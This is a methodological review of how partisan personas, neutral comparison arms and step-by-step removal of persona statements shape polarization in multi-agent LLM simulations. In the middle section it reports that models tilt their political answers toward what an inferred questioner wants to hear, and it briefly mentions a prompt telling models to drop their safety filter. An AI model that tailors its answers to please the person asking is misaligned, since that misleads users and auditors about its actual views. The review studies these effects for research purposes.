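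The 2025 evidence for hardening is also weak. It comes from only ten runs per set-up, and hardening is judged by whether a line fitted to each agent's average scores moves away from the neutral score of 4. With eight combinations, chance could produce a few such lines. The lack of hardening in the Republican pairs is no more reliable, because one agent typically ignored its persona and argued the opposite view. An average that stays in the centre for that reason reflects a failed persona and is little evidence of how committed Republicans affect each other.

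*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports contrary evidence on the role of the neutral party. In its simulation, like-minded groups drifted away from the midpoint, and adding a language model with neutral instructions pulled them back. But unlike the 2025 Neutral, which was there to be persuaded, this model was there to offer its own perspective.

In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) had agents share numerical estimates instead of arguments. The agents estimated facts on which American partisans tend to differ, such as the unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. After each of the first two rounds, an agent saw the average estimate of four others from its own party and could revise its answer. Each party had 35 agents, and the researchers ran the procedure 12 times with GPT-3.5 and with an open model, Vicuna-33B.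 Some agents had a simple persona ("a typical Democrat"), and others had a name, a job and a biography.

GPT-3.5 matched human behaviour best when it was given detailed personas and no instruction to reason step by step. The groups' average error fell by 7.6% of the true value, compared with 33.2% among people. With simple personas it fell by 3.1%. Like-minded agents therefore became somewhat more accurate, and there was no sign that talking to their own side made their estimates wilder. With Vicuna, the changes were too small to show much either way.

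With detailed personas, the party gap averaged 5.2% of the true value in the direction seen in people. With simple personas, it averaged 24.9% in the opposite direction, so "a typical Republican" tended to err in the way human Democrats do. Chuang and colleagues average this gap over all three rounds, which mixes the starting gap with any later change. Their figures show that the wording of a persona can reverse the gap, but not whether contact widened it.

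### Large networks

The clearest report of growing polarization comes from Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*. They ran networks of 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents. Each agent's prompt included only a starting opinion on one issue and a statement that the agent cared about it, with no name, age, background or memories. Opinions had five levels from left to right, and 40% of the agents started at neutral.

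On gun control and abortion, these agents had opinions but no partisan persona. On the third issue, partisan alignment, the opinion was itself a partisan persona, such as "strongly support the Republican Party". Unlike an ordinary persona, though, it changed whenever the agent switched positions.

In each round an agent chose whether to stay with a contact or meet a random new one, tried to persuade that agent, and then updated its own opinion. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on partisan alignment, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. The drop was smallest on partisan alignment, the issue with explicit party labels, so partisan wording can't explain the larger drops on the other two. GPT-4o, Llama-3 and ChatGLM gave comparable results.

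The outcome depended heavily on which agents talked to each other. By the end, between 48.5% and 88.3% of exchanges were between agents in the same camp. When the researchers replaced the self-chosen network with a random or fixed one, a single camp came to dominate. Their polarization score might not show this, because it measures average extremity and ignores which side each agent is on.

The prompt may also cause some of the movement away from neutral. It asks whether the agent has "been persuaded to decide your tendency", which invites an undecided agent to decide, because the neutral option on partisan alignment is to have no tendency. A re-ask control like the one Jang and colleagues used would show how many neutral agents change their answer without receiving any messages. Messages do seem to matter, since adding prominent neutral accounts lowered the polarization score by 28.2%.

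Other network studies also report mixed results. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduced an earlier simulation in which polarization rose on two kinds of network, one with a few very well-connected agents and one with mostly local ties and some shortcuts. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which agents moved towards consensus unless the experimenter induced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing view. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* describes a 2025 study by Cau and colleagues in which identical agents converged because they were more inclined to accept arguments than to reject them. Whether polarization grows in these simulations seems to depend on who hears whom and on how the prompt tells agents to treat disagreement.

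### Partisans and an agent with no party

Agents with partisan personas can also shift the attitudes of agents without one. *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues, March 2026) describes a platform built on Gemini Flash 2.0. In one experiment, ten Republican agents discussed a climate tweet by Joe Biden while a non-partisan observer followed the thread. The observer rated its love and hate for each party from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion. The researchers ran the thread 50 times, then added three Democratic agents.

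| | Ten Republicans | Ten Republicans and three Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Change in love for Republicans | +3.08 | +2.68 |
| Change in hate for Republicans | −1.38 | −0.76 |
| Change in love for Democrats | −1.02 | −0.22 |
| Change in hate for Democrats | +1.74 | +1.64 |
| Observers who took a Republican identity | 64% | 46% |
| Observers who took a Democratic identity | 4% | 2% |

An observer counted as Republican if its love for Republicans was at least 5 and exceeded its love for Democrats, so a small change in either score could change how it was counted. If the second set-up also ran 50 times, the fall from 64% to 46% means 23 Republican observers instead of 32. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The evidence that observers shifted towards the Republicans in both set-ups is much stronger than the evidence that the set-ups differed.

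The observer behaved very differently from the steady default agent in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates. It faced ten partisans instead of two, and it rated its feelings about parties instead of the seriousness of a problem. Observers on this platform also read without replying. Jang and colleagues found that an agent's own earlier turns hold it to a position, and a silent observer has no earlier turns. Whatever the reason, an experimenter who wants a persona-free comparison should run the persona-free agents in separate rooms, because partisans in the same room can pass their politics on to them.

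When Malvicini and colleagues paired one Republican with one Democrat for a short chat about immigration, Democrats afterward rated Republicans 6.0 points warmer on a 0–100 scale, and Republicans rated Democrats 1.1 points warmer. A chat about the meaning of life had almost the same effect. The partisans who pulled an uncommitted observer to one side became, if anything, slightly friendlier when they talked to each other.

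### Whether personas widen the gap or make it grow

There is good evidence that partisan personas make agents start further apart. Michailidis and colleagues found that, before any interaction, agents with full personas exaggerated the gap in warmth between the parties compared with the survey respondents they were based on. There is much less evidence that personas make the gap grow once the agents interact. In mixed debates, Republican agents usually moved towards the other side. The strongest growth was in Piao and colleagues' networks, where the agents had no party on two of the three issues.

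A persona could still slow the later convergence. Suppose the gap between agents without a fixed identity would shrink from 70 points to 30, while the gap between partisans shrinks only from 70 to 55. The persona has then kept the partisans 25 points further apart, even though their gap never grew. The experiments with restated positions make this plausible. Testing it would require two groups with the same starting opinions, only one of which has a party in its prompt.

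The scale can also hide growth. Michailidis and colleagues' agents attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other before they interacted. The gap between their ratings of the two parties therefore started at its maximum and could only stay there or shrink, so competition could show an effect only by keeping it from shrinking.

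## Comparison arms with no persona or a neutral one

To find out how much partisanship contributes to a result, an experimenter needs agents with no politics in the prompt. The experimenter can either delete the persona or replace it with an apolitical one. The two comparisons measure different things, and neither provides a completely blank baseline.

### Deleting the persona

Suppose a partisan agent's prompt reads: "You are a strong Democrat from California. You will debate a ban on assault weapons. Argue for the ban. Five voters will choose the better speaker." The persona-free version drops the first sentence and keeps the rest. If the prompt also included persona instructions such as "stay in character," those would have to be removed too. The base model, memory, number of rounds and prize stay the same.

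Many partisan agents get their side of the debate from the persona. Without it, two copies of one model may argue the same side, leaving nothing to debate. The task instructions should therefore assign the sides in both arms, as "Argue for the ban" does here. Because each agent will then argue its assigned side, its private rating is a better measure of its position than its speech.

The opponent is harder to hold constant. Removing both debaters' personas also changes the kind of opponent each one faces. If the opponent stays partisan, it may pull the plain agent towards its own party, as the Republicans did to the silent observers in Malvicini and colleagues' experiment. A fixed script avoids both problems because every agent, with or without a persona, reads the same prewritten arguments against the ban, none of which mentions a party. However, a scripted opponent can't reply. An experimenter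 who wants live debate can compare debates between partisan agents with debates between plain agents, but the difference will combine the effect of an agent's own persona with the effect of its opponent's.

The task wording also needs the check described earlier, in which the model fills in a blank for the candidate's party. The description of the audience needs a check too, because a plain agent's politics depend partly on who seems to be asking.

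### The politics of the default assistant

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put political questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no system prompt. All six leaned left, and on the 500 survey questions that most divide the American parties, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to 14–43%. The same line from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%. In a smaller test without such a line, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, and the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time.

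Some of the shift may come from the models treating the line as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but they don't think it explains the whole shift. Either way, an experimenter can't measure the default leaning once and subtract it. If a contest's prompt says that the voters are rural conservatives, an agent with no persona may move right because of that audience. Unless the prompt in the non-competitive arm describes the same audience, the move will look like an effect of competing for votes.

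The lean also appears in written answers. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated 1,600 replies to prompts taken from Reddit users. Every model except Grok received more approval, on average, from the liberal side than the conservative side.

The developers' own figures look more balanced. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* set out a test that uses realistic conversations to check for five faults, including giving personal political opinions, presenting the sides unequally and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported a 30% reduction in bias for GPT-5 and found bias in less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. Anthropic has reported an assessment of each of its models since February 2025. The company sends a model paired requests on the same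 topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the replies. The aim, as quoted in Fortune (2025), is to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Anthropic also concedes, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

These results can all be true, since a model may write equally good essays for and against gun control and still choose the Democratic option on a questionnaire. The 0.01% figure also seems to cover all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with politics. Tests of written replies are more relevant to a contest made up of speeches, while results like Törnberg and Schimmel's are more relevant to one that scores positions with a questionnaire. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the default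 needs to be measured again on the model in use.

Even-handedness training also complicates the comparison. A plain agent might keep presenting both sides when votes are at stake, while a partisan persona would let the same model take one side. Competition would then shift only the partisan agents' positions. This interaction between persona and competition would be real, but it would result partly from the developer's policy on political answers, and a model with different training might not show it.

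Adding an instruction to be neutral to a persona-free arm, in order to correct the model's default, would be a mistake. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. An agent instructed to be neutral has been told what position to take, so its low extremity is partly the experimenter's doing.

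### Hedging that looks like moderation

Suppose 100 agents without a partisan persona rate a policy from −3 to +3. Sixty describe both sides and decline to choose, and the other forty give answers two points from the midpoint. If the experimenter counts the sixty refusals as zeros, average extremity, measured as distance from the midpoint, is 0.8. If the experimenter leaves them out, it is 2. Now suppose a partisan persona gets all 100 to answer, with an average extremity of 1.5. The persona has either raised extremity by 0.7 or lowered it by 0.5, depending on how the experimenter handled the refusals.

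Including or excluding refusals can change a bias score substantially. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether models treat legally equivalent conflicts alike when the countries involved change. On its index, where lower means more even-handed, Qwen3.5-122B scored 4.96 with refusals included and 3.56 without them. The same arithmetic applies to studies of political parties.

Automated raters can miss replies that avoid the task. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded replies to 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes scored a pair of replies as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked. Experimenters should therefore count refusals and both-sides answers separately from true midpoint answers, and report extremity with and without the first two groups.

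Telling the model to stop hedging also has side effects. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested a prompt that told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". Across 48 comparisons of agents with personas, scores clearly rose in 18, clearly fell in 15 and showed no clear change in the other 15. Such an instruction may therefore affect some arms more than others, even if every arm includes it.

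### When identical agents agree

Plain agents that do take positions may all take the same one. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025) studied populations of 140 deliberately uniform agents, all running on Mistral-7B or all on Llama-3-8B. The agents had no personality or background, only an opinion on the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. The researchers chose this puzzle because it has no scientific answer for the models to converge on. At each step, one agent argued for its opinion, and a randomly chosen partner accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. Opinions were on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and could move one point at a time.

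The population ended up agreeing with the statement both when opinions started out evenly spread and when about half of the agents started at each extreme. This happened whether the statement said that the ship was the same or that it was completely different, so the agents can't have been converging on a view about ships. Only the Llama populations in which 101 of the 140 agents began in strong disagreement stayed on the disagreeing side.

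The preprint attributes much of this to sycophancy. The version published that August, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), argues instead that the agents agreed selectively, accepting arguments more readily when they favoured the statement. This agreement bias differs from what *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects* (2025) calls topic bias, a pull towards the opinion on the subject that a model absorbed in training. Reversing the statement helps to separate the two, because topic bias favours the same policy under both wordings, whereas agreement bias favours whichever policy the statement supports. An experimenter who asks only about "a ban on assault weapons" could mistake agreement bias for a drift to the left.

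Such convergence also occurs in larger models and outside philosophy. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of agents answered questions with known answers. Of the groups that disagreed at first, roughly 94–99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when the agents reflected instead. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave agents short personas that favoured neither side and started them at the exact midpoint of a scale from −1 to +1 on subsidies for electric cars. After 30 rounds of discussion, the standard deviation of their opinions was about 0.03, and no population had split.

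If agents without partisan personas start in agreement and stay in agreement when nothing is at stake, any split in the competitive version will be easy to see. But a comparison arm like this can't show whether competition widens an existing disagreement, because the agents don't start with one.

### Giving plain agents something to disagree about

The easiest remedy is to assign starting opinions at random, but Cau and colleagues found that agents soon lost the opinions they were assigned. Restating the original opinion at every turn would prevent this, as Jang and colleagues found, but the restated opinion would then work much like a persona. An opinion on guns may also lead the model to infer a party. The best protection is to give the partisan arm the same starting opinions, so that the party is the only difference between the arms.

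Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues come close to making this comparison. Ten agents with one-sentence characters, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, started with opinions spread across the scale. In a second condition, the researchers grouped the agents by starting opinion, told them what each group thought and gave more weight to an agent's own group. In both conditions, opinions started with a standard deviation of 0.47 and the simulation ran for 20 rounds.

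| Base model | Final spread, no groups | Final spread, with groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Every model kept more disagreement with groups than without, though Gemini's difference is too small to mean much. GPT-4.1 was the only model in which the spread of opinions grew beyond its starting value. So group identity can preserve a disagreement that would otherwise fade, even when the starting opinions are the same with and without groups. The effect can't be attributed to the group label alone, because the label came with information about the groups and extra weight for one's own side. The groups also weren't political parties, and each figure comes from only five runs.

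Another option is to give agents different evidence, so that they have a reason to disagree without having an identity. One agent could read a study in which a ban reduced shootings, and another a study in which it made no difference. The disagreement may vanish once they share what they have read, although *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* notes that groups of people often fail to discuss information that only one member holds. The agent with the better study may also win because of that study. The experimenter should therefore shuffle the studies among the slots, and remove the names of any publishers with a known leaning.

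A third way is to run the agents on different base models. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that groups of more varied agents were less likely to lock into a biased consensus. But all six of Törnberg and Schimmel's models leaned left, so the members of a mixed group might differ mainly in how far left they started. Base models also differ in how their answers change over time. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues resurveyed the mixed-opinion agents without any discussion, the spread rose from 0.47 to 0.60 in GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 in Claude Opus 5. An experimenter who mixes models therefore has to rotate them across the slots to balance these differences.

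Varied personalities may be a fourth source of disagreement, but they require giving agents a persona, even if it isn't a political one. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* varied agents' personalities across 991 simulated societies of 100 agents each. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but were less divided into separate camps.

For a study of whether competition widens a gap, random starting opinions seem the best of these, because the experimenter can match them exactly in every arm. The study still needs an arm in which persona-free agents have nothing to win. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families, deliberating agents move outside the range of their starting opinions, which cannot happen in simple averaging models. Two agents that start at +1 and +2 might end at +2.5 without any prize.

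### What a neutral persona adds

A persona-free prompt is shorter than a partisan one and gives the model no character to play, and either difference could change the answers. In a study by da Silva and colleagues, for example, agents rating street photographs gave stronger labels when they had a persona, even though politics hardly affected their ratings. A neutral persona of the same length and format controls for both differences.

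A neutral persona is a better comparison when it is about as long as the partisan one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that richer descriptions of political characters typically moved the larger models further from their persona-free answers than short labels did. If the partisan persona is a page of survey answers, "You are an American" is a poor match. A better match keeps the rest of the page but replaces the vote, the party and the lists of loved and hated political groups with equally long material on topics such as food and weather.

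Suppose an experimenter runs three arms with nothing to win and measures extremity on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Arm | Extremity | Increase on the row above | What the increase reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.5 | – | – |
| Neutral persona | 0.8 | 0.3 | Having a character, and a longer prompt |
| Partisan persona | 2.0 | 1.2 | The political content of the persona |

Without the middle row, the experimenter would attribute the full 1.5 points to politics, when a fifth of that (0.3 points) came from giving the agents any persona at all. If the neutral persona suggests a party, however, the 0.3 points will include some of the political effect.

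### Why no persona is politically blank

Taubenfeld and colleagues gave their default agent the line "You are an American", which sets the debate in the United States but leaves the model's own political leanings in place.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* describes its Neutral debater as apolitical and gives it the prompt "You are Sam, an American." Sam's scores were closer to the Democrat's than to the Republican's, and on Gemma 7B, Sam sometimes took a more extreme position than either partisan. Sam was also told to listen to both sides, while the partisans were told to influence Sam, so differences between them could come from either the personas or the instructions. The researchers also had GPT-4 write longer personas with core beliefs and inner conflicts, but they gave the neutral ones news sources with a "Center" rating, which describes a centrist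 and is therefore also a political identity.

A profile built from a job and hobbies, such as a 45-year-old nurse who likes fishing, is easier to match for length. But occupations are themselves associated with political leanings, and a model that writes the profile can add more. In a typical case from *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model-written profile of a 27-year-old data analyst in New York who plays basketball and practises Mandarin also describes him as a liberal, an atheist and a Democrat.

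Törnberg and Schimmel give a rough idea of how large such leanings are, although in their test the identity belonged to the person asking. They measured how far the models' answers moved away from those of Democrats on the 30 most partisan questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. An "ordinary American" moved the answers by 0.035, a retiree by 0.032 and a student by about −0.01. The conservative Republican moved them by 0.47 and the progressive Democrat by −0.07. The neutral identities had small effects compared with the Republican, but the effects of the "ordinary American" and the retiree were about half the size of the Democrat's. A careless choice of neutral persona could therefore noticeably distort the estimate for Democrats.

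### Testing and balancing a pool

No single persona is blank, so it makes sense to use a pool of personas whose leanings roughly cancel. Li and colleagues had personas with increasing amounts of model-written detail vote in simulated US presidential elections. Personas with only census attributes, such as age, sex, race and state, came closest to the real results. As the model added more detail, the vote moved further left, until every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. These results suggest that the neutral profiles should take their facts from census records and their wording from a fixed template.

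The experimenter can then ask the model repeatedly to guess each character's party from the profile. Profiles that the model nearly always assigns to one party should be discarded. The remaining pool should have equal numbers of profiles that the model tends to label Republican and Democratic. The experimenter should also check how strongly individual profiles lean, because strong leanings in opposite directions can still average out to neutral.

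Profiles should not be selected by how closely their answers match those of the persona-free agents. The two arms would then agree because of the selection, and the 0.3 in the table would shrink towards zero whatever the true effect. Selecting on the guessed party mostly avoids this. The finished pool may still answer to the left of the midpoint, which is fine if the persona-free agents do too. Some profiles will look balanced by luck, so the experimenter should confirm the result with fresh calls before assigning the pool to slots at random.

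The next check is the solo questionnaire on the contest's topic. The Political Compass Test is a poor choice here because, by Törnberg and Schimmel's count, it has 36 right-leaning statements and only 20 left-leaning ones. Adding a question with no political content also helps. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* included a neutral topic in every society, which showed that one measure had failed to replicate across model families because of the models' answering style. If a "neutral" nurse gives stronger answers about breakfast as well as about guns, the persona has probably changed how firmly the model answers rather than its politics.

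### Whether persona-free agents are the right comparison

Researchers who simulate electorates can object that political identity is what they want to study. They can argue that voters have parties, families and grudges, and that an agent without these is an ordinary assistant whose behavior in a contest tells us nothing about elections. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' findings give this objection some support. Their populations never split from a neutral start, and large divisions lasted only with committed personas or group identity, so an arm without either might have little polarization to study.

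The objection mostly succeeds when the claim is about people. An agent with no persona doesn't represent a voter without a party, and a neutral persona represents independents only if its answers resemble those of real independents. For such claims, the useful comparison is between partisan agents that have something to win and partisan agents that don't, checked against people in the same two situations.

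The objection fails for claims about AI agents in general. Most agents that write code or book travel have no party affiliation, so a result from partisan agents alone may not apply to them, however realistic their personas were.

Some deployed agents, such as a campaign's chatbot, have a political role. Their persona is part of the product, so the experimenter can hold it fixed and vary the competition. A persona-free arm still helps developers decide what to change. If agents without a persona also become more extreme when they compete for votes, rewriting the chatbot's persona won't solve the problem.

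Published experiments, including Ma and colleagues' *The Hunger Game Debate*, have made persona-free agents compete. But *The Hunger Game Debate* has no partisan debaters. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues varied how committed their agents were, but gave them no prize to compete for. No study published by late 2026 appears to have compared partisan and persona-free agents in the same political contest, with and without a prize.

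## Removing and rewording the partisan statements one at a time

A persona-free arm shows the effect of a whole persona, but not which sentences cause it. To identify those sentences, an experimenter can use ablation, deleting the partisan statements in stages and rerunning the simulation after each deletion. Ablation also suits studies of voters, where agents with no politics would be a poor comparison.

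Michailidis and colleagues ran an unusually detailed ablation on personas built from the 2020 American National Election Studies. The personas contain four kinds of partisan statement, and the researchers deleted three of these kinds cumulatively.

| Version | Lists of loves and hates | "You are a strong Democrat" | "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020" | "You consider yourself slightly liberal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
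| Full persona | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No lists | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No lists or party | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| No lists, party or vote | – | – | – | Yes |

Every version also keeps the respondent's demographics, interests and choice of the country's most important problems.

Each agent first answered a questionnaire about the two parties, then joined a simulated version of Twitter. At each step, one agent read ten posts and either reposted one, shared a news headline with a comment, or did nothing. If it reposted, it saw the author's public biography and follower count and decided whether to follow the author. The main runs had 500 agents and 5,000 steps, or about ten turns per agent, and the researchers repeated each run with ten random seeds. Because GPT-5.4 mini was expensive, its runs had only 200 agents and 2,000 steps, which is also about ten turns per agent. The results below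 come from GPT-4o mini. The researchers report consistent results with GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2.

### Answers before any contact

With the full persona, the agents' thermometer gap (warmth towards their own party minus warmth towards the other) was about 15 points wider than the survey respondents' gap. Deleting the lists of loves and hates alone removed the excess. Further deletions made the agents' gap narrower than the respondents'.

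The lists nearly contain the answer to this question, and they may also exaggerate it. Suppose a respondent rated the Democrats at 91 and the Republicans at 9, a gap of 82. The persona expresses these ratings as "love" and "hate", which the model may convert back to 100 and 0, a gap of 100.

On the other questions, deleting the lists changed almost nothing. Agents still credited their own party with the good traits and the other party with the bad ones, and they still strongly preferred to follow members of their own party. Both gaps began to shrink only when the party label was deleted too. The lists' small effect on following is a little surprising, since one might expect a list of hated groups to affect whom an agent follows.

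After all three deletions, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow a member of the other party. For comparison, Michailidis and colleagues cite Halberstam and Knight's study of Twitter during the 2012 US elections, in which 33% of liberal users followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. The comparison is rough because the agents answered a hypothetical question, while the Twitter figures count real follows by people interested enough in politics to follow politicians.

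With the full persona, the two parties' agents were equally reluctant to follow each other. A difference emerged only as the statements were removed, and it's unclear whether it is realistic. The 2012 data show a similar asymmetry, but a 2021 field experiment on Twitter by Mosleh and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side about equally. The difference may come from the models, which Nudo and colleagues found to caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

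### Links between the parties

To measure segregation in the simulated network, Michailidis and colleagues use the E-I index, which compares external links (between the parties) with internal links (within a party):

$$\text{E-I}=\frac{L_{\text{ext}}-L_{\text{int}}}{L_{\text{ext}}+L_{\text{int}}}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 links connect a Democrat with a Republican and the other 900 connect members of the same party, the index is (100 − 900)/1,000 = −0.8. It is −1 when no link crosses party lines and 0 when half the links do.

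The index that random linking would produce depends on the party mix of the agents. If the two parties are the same size, about half of random links cross party lines and the index is close to 0. If 70% of the agents are Democrats, about 42% of random links cross party lines and the index is about −0.16. Every arm should therefore have the same party mix.

With full personas, agents formed almost no links across party lines, even though the feed favoured posts from the other side. Deleting only the lists did not change this. Deleting the party label as well produced the largest rise in the index, and the rise was statistically significant. Democratic agents came close to real-world figures only after the vote was also deleted.

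Michailidis and colleagues describe the change as a move from "complete segregation toward almost full integration". That seems too strong, given one of their own benchmarks. In a network of US legislators on Twitter, 21.5% of connections crossed party lines, giving an index of 0.215 − 0.785 = −0.57. A simulated network that approaches this benchmark still has nearly four links within a party for every link between parties.

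Strong partisans also received more reposts when agents had the full persona, and this correlation weakened as the partisan statements were removed. But it was slight to begin with. *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), an earlier workshop version of the study, plots it on a scale that ends at 0.1. The workshop version also reported that agents with reduced personas tended to form tighter clusters, but the larger study found no significant change in clustering with any model.

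### Public biographies and private personas

The researchers first deleted the statements only from the public biographies, which barely affected the network. They then deleted them from the private personas as well, which produced the large changes described above. They conclude that an agent's private instructions matter more than how other agents perceive it.

The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain, because agents can recognize a partisan by more than a biography. When the researchers edited only the biographies, the private personas still contained lines like "You are a strong Democrat", so an agent's posts could still reveal its party. Agents read one of an author's posts just before deciding whether to follow that author.

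The design also has no version with reduced personas and unedited biographies, so it cannot show whether biographies matter more once agents have milder instructions. The distinction between personas and biographies matters for studies of competition, in which voters or followers react to what an agent says in public and never see its persona.

### Why the order of deletion matters

In a cumulative design, the effect of deleting a statement depends on which statements have already gone. Suppose that the lists and the party label are each enough, on their own, to keep the parties apart. A hypothetical experiment might then give these results:

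| Lists | Party label | E-I index |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | −0.9 |
| Deleted | Present | −0.9 |
| Present | Deleted | −0.9 |
| Deleted | Deleted | −0.4 |

The party label and the lists are each enough to cause the segregation, so an experimenter who deletes them one at a time will blame whichever is deleted second. For example, an experimenter who deletes the lists first will see no change, then a rise of 0.5 after deleting the label, and will conclude that the label caused the segregation.

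Michailidis and colleagues' main results follow the first of these patterns. Removing the lists did not change cross-party links, but then removing the party label changed them greatly. This sequence alone can't show whether the label caused all of the separation or whether the lists could have kept the parties apart without it. Deleting only the lists or only the label helps to distinguish these possibilities. If deleting the label alone has as large an effect as deleting both, the lists were irrelevant to the network. If neither deletion has an effect alone, the statements duplicate each other. The researchers chart each deletion separately in an appendix, and in their checklist they ask others to report both single and cumulative effects.

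### Salience and the soccer test

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a few sentences may have such a large effect because of their salience, meaning how much weight they carry in the model's decisions. A person may think about their party only at elections, but the model receives "You are a strong Democrat" every time it chooses a post, a headline or an account to follow. In the workshop version, Michailidis and Santos stated outright that cross-party links were lacking because models treated persona statements as instructions. In the later study, Michailidis and colleagues present salience as one possible explanation.

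The researchers added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half to test whether political statements dominate because the personas contain little else. Political polarization stayed the same in every version, so the extra material didn't dilute the political statements. But as the researchers deleted political statements, agents increasingly sorted themselves by their feelings about soccer. This increase was uneven and soon levelled off, and the soccer divide never became as large as the political one.

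The growing divide over soccer fits the salience explanation, because the remaining statements seem to gain weight. Adding soccer did not dilute politics, but this is weaker evidence either way. The paper's example persona has 17 statements, five of which give a vote, a party, an ideology, or lists of loves and hates, so adding one about soccer lowers the political share only from 5 in 17 to 5 in 18. Adding a page about food and football might have had more effect.

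The agents' short public biographies might also explain the divide over soccer. The model writes them from the personas, and with less politics to mention, it may have written more about soccer, which would make soccer fans easier for other agents to recognize. Salience alone can't explain how much a statement divides the agents, because "You love soccer" is as blunt as "You love Democrats" but divided them less. Models have presumably learned from their training text that people choose their company by party more than by sport.

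The researchers suggest that personas built from interviews might reduce the problem, because people who talk freely tend to bring up what matters to them. Nudo and colleagues found that adding posts users had chosen to write made the agents more partisan, which gives some reason to doubt this. But those users had all posted at least 50 times about an election, so the sample posts were full of politics. Interviews about people's whole lives might not have the same effect.

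Michailidis and colleagues warn that adding "You never talk about politics" could backfire, much as "you belong to no party" could in a campaign prompt.

### What the most reduced persona still contains

An agent that considers itself "slightly liberal" still has a partisan persona, because the prompt states an ideology. The experiment therefore measures the difference between heavily and mildly partisan agents. It has no persona-free arm, so it doesn't measure the whole role-play effect. It also doesn't test whether the deletions would bring agents' positions on guns or taxes closer to the midpoint, because its outcomes are feelings, trait judgments and network links.

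The researchers also did not vary competition. The feed rules, available actions and news were the same for every version of the personas. The results show that persona wording alone can produce a segregated network, so it is a plausible rival explanation when someone attributes segregation to competition. They can't show how large the effect of competition would be.

No version matches every real-world benchmark. Without the lists, agents are about as warm towards the parties as the survey respondents, but they still form almost no links across party lines. Republican agents approach the real figures for links once the party label is removed. Democratic agents do so only once the vote is removed as well, and by then the thermometer gap is too small. Michailidis and colleagues therefore advise using ablation to learn how sensitive a conclusion is, rather than to search for the correct persona.

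Deleting a partisan statement removes information about the agent's party as well as the emphasis on it. Real voters know which party they support, and an agent that hasn't been told its party can hardly favour it. Some of the drop in polarization may therefore come from the missing information rather than from milder partisanship. Rewording the statement can separate these effects. For example, "You usually vote for Democrats, though you rarely think about it" keeps the party but makes it less important, provided that the model doesn't emphasize it anyway.

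### The same persona in a different layout

Rewording has its own risks, because models can react strongly to changes that look trivial to a person. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that changing a persona from prose to a bullet list moved cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, their main model. Michailidis and colleagues mention this result, but the personas weren't partisan. They told agents to play a game strategically, and the researchers didn't measure polarization.

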